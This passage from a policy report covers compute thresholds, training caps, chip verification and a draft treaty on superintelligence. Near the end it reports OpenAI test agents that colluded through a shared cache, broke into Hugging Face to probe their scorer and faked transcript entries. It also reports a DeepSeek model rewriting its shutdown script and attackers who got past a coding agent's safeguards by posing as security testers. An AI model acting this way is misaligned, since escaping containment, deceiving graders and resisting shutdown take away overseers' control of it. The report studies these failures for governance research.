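6 × (32 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP

This is less than 1/4,000 of the EU threshold. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 1,600 hours to do this much computation, which would cost about $3,200 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

One remedy is to include the compute used to train the earlier models. The original Qwen model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, took 3.3 × 10^24. The sum is 6.8 × 10^24, so even this generous count falls below 10^25 and would not have triggered the EU's presumption, though the Commission could have designated the model.

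In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that instead covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. That would cover a large company's effort to copy a rival's best model, but not a distillation as cheap as DeepSeek's, which cost less than a thousandth of that amount.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In pretraining, which used to take nearly all of the training compute, a language model learns to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning heavily. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes successful approaches more likely. This often makes the model much better at mathematics and code while adding little to the total training compute.

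DeepSeek reported spending about $294,000 to turn V3 into R1, about 5% of the roughly $5.6 million it reported for V3's main training. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. It was close to the frontier when it came out, although its training compute was around a third of the EU's threshold.

The same shift has happened with models above the thresholds. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company put more effort into the later stages of training.

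Lawmakers foresaw part of this problem. Both the EU and California count computation used after pretraining, and the EU also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler opposed counting later training in 2024. They argued that the known relationships between compute and performance concerned pretraining, that later training usually added only about 1% to the computation, and that the total would need endless recounting because many companies adapt each model.

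The 1% figure is out of date. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the share at 10% to 20% in mid-2025 and expected it to rise. When xAI introduced Grok 4 that July, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A regulator that counted only pretraining would miss about half the compute used to train such a model.

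Even a complete count of training operations understates what the model can do, because a threshold counts all operations equally. An operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more skill in some areas than one spent on pretraining.

The problem is greater when a different company does the later training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. This spares the thousands of businesses that make small adjustments to open models. But judging by cost, R1's extra training used far less than a third of V3's training compute. Had an outside company done that work, it would not normally have counted as the provider of a new model under the guidelines.

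### Compute spent when the model runs

A reasoning model such as o1 works through a problem at length before answering, and it usually does better with more time. This computation happens after training, when someone uses the model, so training compute does not include it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a smaller version of o1 that OpenAI released alongside it in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That was the threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed the same month.

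Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, would perform some tasks as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold.

Longer reasoning, however, uses more compute for every answer. If each answer takes 100 times as many tokens, a given set of chips can produce at most about a hundredth as many answers. This limit helps little if a single answer is dangerous, such as the missing step in making a pathogen. It helps more against harms that need constant work on a large scale, such as thousands of AI agents attacking computer networks at once. Running those agents takes a lot of chips, which regulators can look for even if the model's training history is unremarkable.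 The reporting rule for big clusters in the 2023 order would have helped them do this, but no current American law replaces it.

### Closing the loopholes

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), look at how a developer might use such techniques to stay under a legal threshold. They examine four:

- fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model
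- reusing an existing model to help train a new one, as in distillation
- expanding a trained model by adding parameters to it, instead of starting again
- using much more compute than normal when the model runs

Broadly, the defence against the first three is to count compute cumulatively, so that a new model's total includes the operations used for the models it builds on. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, expanded it, and trained the larger version with another 9 × 10^25, the law would count 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over a 10^26 threshold even though neither run passed it alone.

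Cumulative counting works well against a company that divides up its own work, because the company has all the records. It is harder to apply when the earlier model belongs to someone else. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so a company that distilled one might have no figure to add. Cumulative counting also conflicts with the one-third rule, because if every model inherited its ancestor's full total, a student who adjusted a large open model over a weekend would be above the EU threshold.

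Run-time compute can't sensibly be added to the training total, since it depends on how people use the model and grows for as long as they keep using it. Regulators can instead test the model with as much run-time compute as a well-funded user could give it, and apply the duties if it does well enough. This measures capability instead of counting operations. The Commission can already do this under its power to designate models below the threshold, though only for models that come to its attention.

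The Commission's record there is not encouraging. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as Gao (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's enforcement powers began only the following month, so the case is better evidence of how it gets information than of whether it is willing to act.

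### How many models the thresholds catch

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. Companies announced about two such models a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would now be around 65, and it is probably higher because compute has become cheaper and more plentiful. For 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI projected about 10 models by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these figures are estimates because leading developers have mostly stopped publishing training details.

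Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. They also tested a moving threshold, which would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The number of new models it covers would stay fairly steady, at about 14 to 16 a year.

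The lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is no longer very expensive to reach. On H100s running at 40% of peak speed and rented at $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $14 million, and 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much. Most universities and small companies still can't afford $14 million, but plenty of medium-sized technology companies can. Some of their models will be several generations behind the frontier.

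An office that must follow 300 models will examine each one less closely than an office that follows 15. A moving threshold limits the number of models to follow, but it drops older models that are still as dangerous as before. It would suit a regulator that mainly wants to understand new risks as they appear. A fixed threshold makes more sense for a known danger, where any model past a certain level needs the same safeguards, whatever other models can do.

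### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a frontier safety law should cover the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, rather than models above a training-compute threshold. They suggest identifying these companies by their annual spending on AI research or on compute. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers at the company level, because the risks come from the whole company and the products change too fast to regulate one by one.

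They also argue that "training compute" is getting harder to define. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, a regulator must decide whether to count the lost work. A model may one day keep learning while people use it, in which case training never ends. Developers are also using AI to do AI research. If a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a model below the threshold, the law needs a way to treat the second model. Each state could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them under the threshold.

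Spending is easier to establish, at least for companies that already keep audited accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a regulator would know most of the covered companies before they began a new model. The duties could also extend to matters that have little to do with any single model, such as protecting secret algorithms or guarding against an employee sabotaging a safety system. O1-mini would have been covered from the start because OpenAI made it.

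California's law is already partly entity-based, since its strictest duties apply only to developers that meet both a training threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million. But revenue is a poor measure, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell yet could train one of the world's largest models and avoid the duty to publish a risk plan. A threshold based on spending would cover such a laboratory.

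A spending test can miss small developers that build dangerous models. The objections about algorithms and distillation apply here too, because both make capable models cheaper as well as reducing the compute they need. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, a company that spent $50 million distilling a dangerous model would be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that model-based rules may still have a role. A law could reasonably use both triggers, with spending to identify the companies that need constant supervision and a capability test to identify dangerous models from anyone else. Companies might also try to divide their spending among affiliates, though California's law already prevents a similar tactic by counting the revenue of a whole corporate group.

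An entity-based rule targets companies, so it is easy to confuse with the actor-based controls in export law, but it applies regardless of nationality. An American and a Chinese developer with the same budget would have the same duties if both were within the law's reach, and neither would lose access to chips. Such a rule cannot be used for strategic denial, because its heaviest burden would fall on the American companies at the frontier.

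## What would it take to license or cap large training runs?

The laws of the EU, California and New York do not limit the size of a training run. Some researchers want governments to control the run itself, for every developer in every country. Their proposals use three designs. Under licensing, a developer needs permission before starting a large run. A fixed ceiling forbids any run above a set number of FLOP. A growth limit is a ceiling that rises on a schedule, so models can still get bigger, but more slowly.

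### Three designs

A licence lets officials review each planned training run and approve the harmless ones. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training, so officials would probably have to judge the developer's precautions instead, such as its security and its plans for testing.

A fixed ceiling requires no judgement about individual runs, so it is simpler to apply and leaves less room for lobbying. However, it also stops safe projects along with dangerous ones unless the rules exempt the safe ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and several other proposals use this design. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drafted a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

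*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) proposed the best-known growth limit. The largest training run could grow by at most 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year, which is 58%. At the time, it was growing more than threefold a year. Starting from 10^24 FLOP in 2022, the limit would be 6.3 × 10^24 in 2026, 10^25 in 2027 and 10^26 in 2032. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after training it with an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which this schedule would not have allowed until 2029. Nardo set the starting date in the past so that countries wanting a looser limit could not get one by delaying the talks.

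The schedule also counts algorithmic improvements, which makes it stricter than it looks. If a major innovation cuts the compute needed for a given performance to a third, a model that uses it counts as three times as large. If algorithms improved that much every year and every gain counted, the number of operations a developer could actually perform would fall by almost half each year (1.58 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53). Counting improvements would keep the limit from going out of date, but someone would have to measure them, and developers would dispute the figures.

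A ceiling could also rise once certain conditions are met, rather than on a fixed date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. For example, a panel of experts might have to agree that developers had learned to control more powerful systems. Governments may be reluctant to leave this decision to a panel. None of the arms and environmental treaties that Finke reviewed specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end.

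### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal combines a licence with a ceiling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. In November 2025 its researchers published a full draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The main limits are:

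- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who first see the code and data.
- Any group of linked chips faster than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, under monitoring.

People could keep using existing models, including those above the ceiling. A technical body could grant exemptions for work such as self-driving cars and medicine.

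The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties, and DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024 exceeded it. A training run at the ceiling costs around a million dollars. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives several reasons for going so low. One is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to create a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. The institute compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It also expects algorithms to improve during the one or two years before a treaty could take effect, and it thinks the best models of 2025 might already have been close to some dangerous abilities.

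Another reason is that a mistake would be hard to reverse. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the same institute, notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. If a developer trained a dangerous model, inspectors could not be sure that the developer had deleted every copy. They would then have to watch very small groups of chips in case one was running the model.

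These are good reasons for a margin of safety, but they don't determine a particular number, since the same uncertainty would also justify 10^23 FLOP or a ban on all training. The best evidence for 10^24 is that developers had trained dozens of larger models by mid-2025 without a catastrophe, so models below that level are probably safe with the methods of the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls its choice a gamble and expects negotiators to revisit it.

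The 16-chip rule supports the ceiling because a cluster small enough to go undeclared could do small jobs but would be impractically slow for a forbidden one. Sixteen H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

The treaty would apply activity-based controls to members and actor-based controls to non-members. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, but officials would by default deny sales to any country that had not joined. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, each with a veto, so a French company would need both countries' approval to train a medium-sized model in France.

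*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, revised in 2025, describes a milder scheme. Its ceiling on training is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher, and companies would register runs above 10^25 FLOP with a US agency. It would also limit the speed at which anyone may run a model to 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A cluster working at that speed would reach the training ceiling in just under four months. The scheme would begin with a US request, on national security grounds, covering every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. This ceiling would disrupt far less research, but it is safe only if every model trained with less than 10^27 FLOP is safe.

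### How many chips a ceiling allows

To find out how many chips a run needs, divide its total compute by what one chip can do in the time available. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and 90 days are about 7.8 million seconds. For a run of 10^26 FLOP:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 H100s

The table gives the same calculation for other limits. The power figures use 1.25 kilowatts per chip and leave out cooling.

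| Training compute | H100s for a 90-day run | Power | Use in the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 4 kW | Draft treaty: approval needed above this |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.4 MW | Draft treaty: ceiling |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4 MW | Aguirre: registration above this |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 40 MW | None (California's reporting threshold) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 400 MW | Aguirre: ceiling |

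A developer that can wait longer needs fewer chips. About 8,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. Using newer chips also reduces the number. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so 14,000 of them could finish the same run in 90 days, or half as many if all the work could be done with 8-bit numbers.

Better algorithms have a larger effect. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, matching today's 32,000-chip model would take about 11,000 H100s next year and 1,200 in three years. At the fastest, it would take about 540 next year. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would by then allow much more capable models than it does today, and someone evading the ceiling could match today's models with far less hardware.

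### What inspectors would have to check

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to what another party does. To verify a limit on training, inspectors need to know where the chips are, who is running them and what was run on them.

New chips are the easiest to find because the supply chain is narrow. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. Existing chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Many of the rest probably belong to known firms too, which might leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place could finish a training run of 10^26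 FLOP in three days.

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same type of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. These findings assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a facility with as many as 100,000 H100s.

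Low caps on training compute are much harder to enforce than high ones. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs a facility that is very hard to conceal. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 320 chips, which could fit in an ordinary commercial building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of 16 H100s, and says it gave little weight to ease of monitoring.

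The draft treaty would require each member to register its larger clusters within 120 days, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Governments could begin such a register with sales records and compulsory declarations. The register would be only as complete as those records, and the United States already has trouble tracing chips that its own companies sold.

Identifying who runs the chips matters less for a universal limit than for export controls, because the limit applies equally to everyone. Inspectors would still need to know who each customer is, because otherwise a developer could split a forbidden run among several cloud companies. One proposal would have each provider count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches the limit. Providers would also have to share their counts.

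The last check is the hardest. Under the draft treaty, the operator would declare each job, and inspectors would repeat some of them to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the links between chips, which could then still answer users' questions but could not easily train a large model. Ansari rates how ready the main tools are:

| Tool | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and equipment records | Usable now |
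| Power monitoring | Usable now to find big sites, but not to tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Software that recognises training | Usable now with a cooperative operator; untested against deliberate evasion |
| Identity checks on customers | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | Need research and development |

The software in the third row recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That would be good enough to choose sites for inspection, but a developer breaking a treaty would disguise its work. Reporting is also vulnerable to deception. The 2023 US executive order showed that a government could set up compulsory reporting, but nobody tested whether developers would report honestly.

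The H100 already contains counters that record its operations, but engineers added them for debugging, and a determined owner could alter the readings. A stronger design would put a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to check every instruction. In *Part III* of a study of such devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival governments could trust them. Each side could supply its own checking processor, and the device would lock if their results differed. Inspectors would also take random devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand and someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of those.

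Estimates of how long this would take differ. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would move their chips to licensed sites and let each other's auditors in. According to the blog, the monitoring equipment would be ready in one or two years. Counters inside chips could take up to eight years to develop and spread, according to figures Ansari cites. Plan A can be quicker because auditors would watch whole buildings and not have to wait for new chips. If monitoring failed, the auditors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off, but all the useful work those chips were doing would stop.

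According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States could be confident of tracking at least 98.5% of China's chips under Plan A. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had AI compute equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. If 1.5% of that went untracked, it would equal about 30,000 H100s, almost enough for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP.

### Power over computing

Critics object that a worldwide limit would give governments sweeping power over computing. Scher and colleagues propose gathering AI chips in supervised buildings, inspecting training runs and tracking researchers, and they accept that a state could abuse parts of this plan. They argue that the present course is worse, because the first superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict publication of some nuclear research.

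The reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is possible fairly soon. Anyone who doubts this will think the controls give up a definite freedom to guard against a speculative danger. The objection is also much stronger against a low ceiling. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would affect a handful of very large companies, whereas a limit of 10^24 FLOP, with approval needed from 10^22, would also affect university laboratories and start-ups.

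Controls could eventually extend to ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, which leaves consumer hardware alone at first. But if production of consumer chips seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, governments might have to cap it or require designs that cannot train AI. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly to avoid monitoring consumer computers, which they say would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

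Governments might also exempt themselves. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban could stockpile chips in advance and may refuse to open military data centres to a rival's inspectors. The draft treaty partly addresses the inspection problem by letting sensitive sites rely more on automatic monitoring and less on foreign inspectors.

Barnett responds by citing the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The precedent shows that rivals will accept intrusive checks when they are frightened enough. It offers less reassurance about cheating, because a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads each, while a single hidden cluster could defeat a treaty meant to stop anyone from ever building a superintelligence.

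### Ageing limits and growing stockpiles

A fixed ceiling, like a training-compute threshold, goes out of date, so Finke expects AI to keep advancing even under a ceiling below the current frontier. One remedy is to lower the ceiling regularly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel lower it when a smaller training run matches an older, larger one on a broad set of tests. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

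Lower limits make hidden sites harder to find, so Scher and colleagues would also forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do such research, few enough for inspectors to interview. The ban would help keep the cap from becoming outdated, but it adds to the worry about state power. It would also become less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

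Continued chip production during a pause in training is a separate difficulty, because a country that cheats or withdraws would then have far more compute than when the pause began. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares the extra chips to dry tinder and warns that a badly managed pause could lead to faster and more dangerous progress afterwards.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this problem for two countries that have both paused. The country that is behind could secretly resume, and the leader would have to notice and respond before the other caught up. In the main example, compute doubles every six months, and the time a cheating country needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost more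 than the agreement was worth to the two countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile for about 32 months. At double the cost, it would not work even at the start.

These figures illustrate how the problem works and are not forecasts, because Gan assumed most of the inputs. Still, Plan A's pause would last five years, from 2035 to 2040. At the model's growth rate, compute would double ten times in that period, reaching 1,024 times its starting level.

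The obvious answer is to limit chip production as well. The draft treaty would let its council cap annual output at roughly what is needed to replace worn-out chips and expand approved uses. That would remove most of the growth that drives the result in Gan's model, but chipmakers would lose a lot of business. A notice period would help with open withdrawals from the treaty. Finke suggests four months, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

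### Where governments stand

Scher and colleagues wrote in their draft that neither the United States nor China was then worried enough to agree to a halt. By December 2026 both governments were talking about keeping AI under human control, but neither had endorsed a limit on training compute. On 8 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quoted the remark and argued that it would be foolish not to find out what China would accept.

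After a summit later that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a binding version would govern only how armed forces use a finished model, so developers could still train models of any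 size.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, but the proposal sets no compute limit. The independent checks could still help prepare for one, because Bessent's objection to a pause will remain until each government can verify that the other has stopped.

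## Does the danger of a frontier model depend on who trains it?

If Chinese companies would build more dangerous models than American companies would, keeping chips from them helps to prevent a catastrophe. If anyone who trains a large enough model endangers the world, a limit on everyone makes more sense. Which is closer to the truth depends partly on the kind of catastrophe.

### Five routes to catastrophe

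| Route | What happens | What matters most about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and nobody can stop it | Care in training, testing and containing the model |
| Misuse by outsiders | A user gets the model's help to make a pathogen or attack vital computer systems | Care over safeguards and customers |
| Use by the state | The government that commands the model uses it to attack or coerce others | Intent, chiefly the government's |
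| Seizure of power at home | A ruler or company head uses the model to escape courts and elections | Outside oversight |
| Theft or release of the weights | Others obtain the file that contains the model and use it as they like | Security, and willingness to publish |

A developer's nationality is a poor guide to the risk that it will lose control of a model. No government or company wants its own model to escape, and developers in different countries train models in much the same way. A country's laws can make developers more careful, but some of these laws also cover foreign developers. The EU's testing requirements, for example, apply to any developer that sells a large enough model there.

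People in one country can misuse a model developed in another. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The group told the agent that the work was defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, although only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers did not need a Chinese model, because they could get round the safeguards on an American one.

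A developer's nationality is most informative about deliberate use by a state, since a government can buy from companies on its territory or compel them to help. But an official in Taipei and one in Tehran would disagree about which country's models to fear. A developer's good intentions also offer limited protection. The Washington Post reported a link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg he did not know how the system had been used. The link is unproven, but his answer suggests that a developer may not learn what a state does with its model.

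Seizing power at home would take fewer accomplices if AI could replace officials and soldiers who might refuse to help. Courts, legislators and journalists can still obstruct an attempt, though their freedom to do so differs greatly between countries. China's Communist Party already rules without contested elections, so the danger there is mostly that AI would make its rule permanent. The United States has more institutions that could resist, but its companies have the most capable models, and the person seizing power might run one of those companies.

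A foreign government that stole the weights of a carefully built model could train away its safeguards. A company that publishes its model's weights for download lets anyone do the same. Nationality has not been a stable guide to which companies do this. American companies such as Meta pioneered the open release of large models, but Chinese companies now lead it. In mid-2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models that it thought might lead in cyber capability, and both were Chinese.

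A downloaded model lacks the filters its provider runs alongside it. In tests by the Chinese safety group Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The developer was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how people would get the model.

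### Three views of the builder

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can yet build a superintelligence safely, so it hardly matters who tries. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants, yet people invented contraception.

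Some argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to take resources and prevent anyone from interfering, and would be capable enough to succeed. Engineers usually learn to make machines safe by watching early ones fail, but nobody would survive this failure to learn from it. By this argument, a careful American company and a careless Chinese one would cause the same disaster. The argument covers only AI far more capable than people, built with methods like today's. The maker could still matter for a weaker model, such as one that could help a terrorist but could not escape its developer's control.

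In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...". The risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. The risk that people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. Amodei believes a careful company can also get its rivals to follow good practice, because job candidates and customers reward it. He thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

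Amodei's point about the builder's choices concerns how careful each company is, while his point about authoritarian states concerns what a government would do with a powerful model. A developer in an authoritarian state might be more careful than one in a democracy. Someone could therefore agree that China's government must not get powerful AI first and still doubt that American companies are any better than Chinese ones at keeping control of their models. Amodei has a commercial interest in both claims, since they justify his company's work and count against its Chinese competitors.

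Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree most about whether methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that models have turned out to be psychologically complex, with a mix of humanlike motives absorbed from text, and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would remake the world as thoroughly as one that wanted only one. Experiments on current models can test Amodei's description of them but cannot settle this dispute, which is about systems that do not exist yet.

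Others put more weight on competence and outside checks, which can differ as much between two companies in one country as between countries. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey come close to this view in *Sovereign by necessity?*. They argue that much of the near-term danger from AI hacking comes from how people deploy and contain models, and that any organisation can practise containment on its own computers. They think regulators concentrate on the terms of a model's release and neglect its deployment. Their article does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because it is about cyber security, and measures that contain a present-day agent might not contain a superintelligence.

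### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence of a developer losing control of its models comes from OpenAI. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outside researchers work in its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

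OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. One agent set up a message board by creating folders in the store's cache, and about 1,200 agents used it.

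Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these and passed. But they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents ran their own code on the company's servers, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Some agents also learned to fake entries in their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

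Woodward and Rogoyski blame people for disabling the safeguards and isolating the test poorly, and say the models only followed their instructions. The transcripts support the criticism of OpenAI but not the claim about instructions. The agents found each other through an ordinary weakness in a shared software store, which better isolation would have closed. But nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.

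Yudkowsky and Soares could point to the same reasoning as a sign that training had produced aims nobody chose. Amodei could answer that a more careful developer would have prevented the attack. The investigation does not show who is right, because it did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether the agents would have done anything worse.

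OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important beyond what they note in their report. They also had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable.

Other companies have had similar trouble. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents at major AI companies. METR's incidents come from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. All four are American, so the incidents don't show whether Chinese developers control their agents better or worse.

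### An outside look at Anthropic

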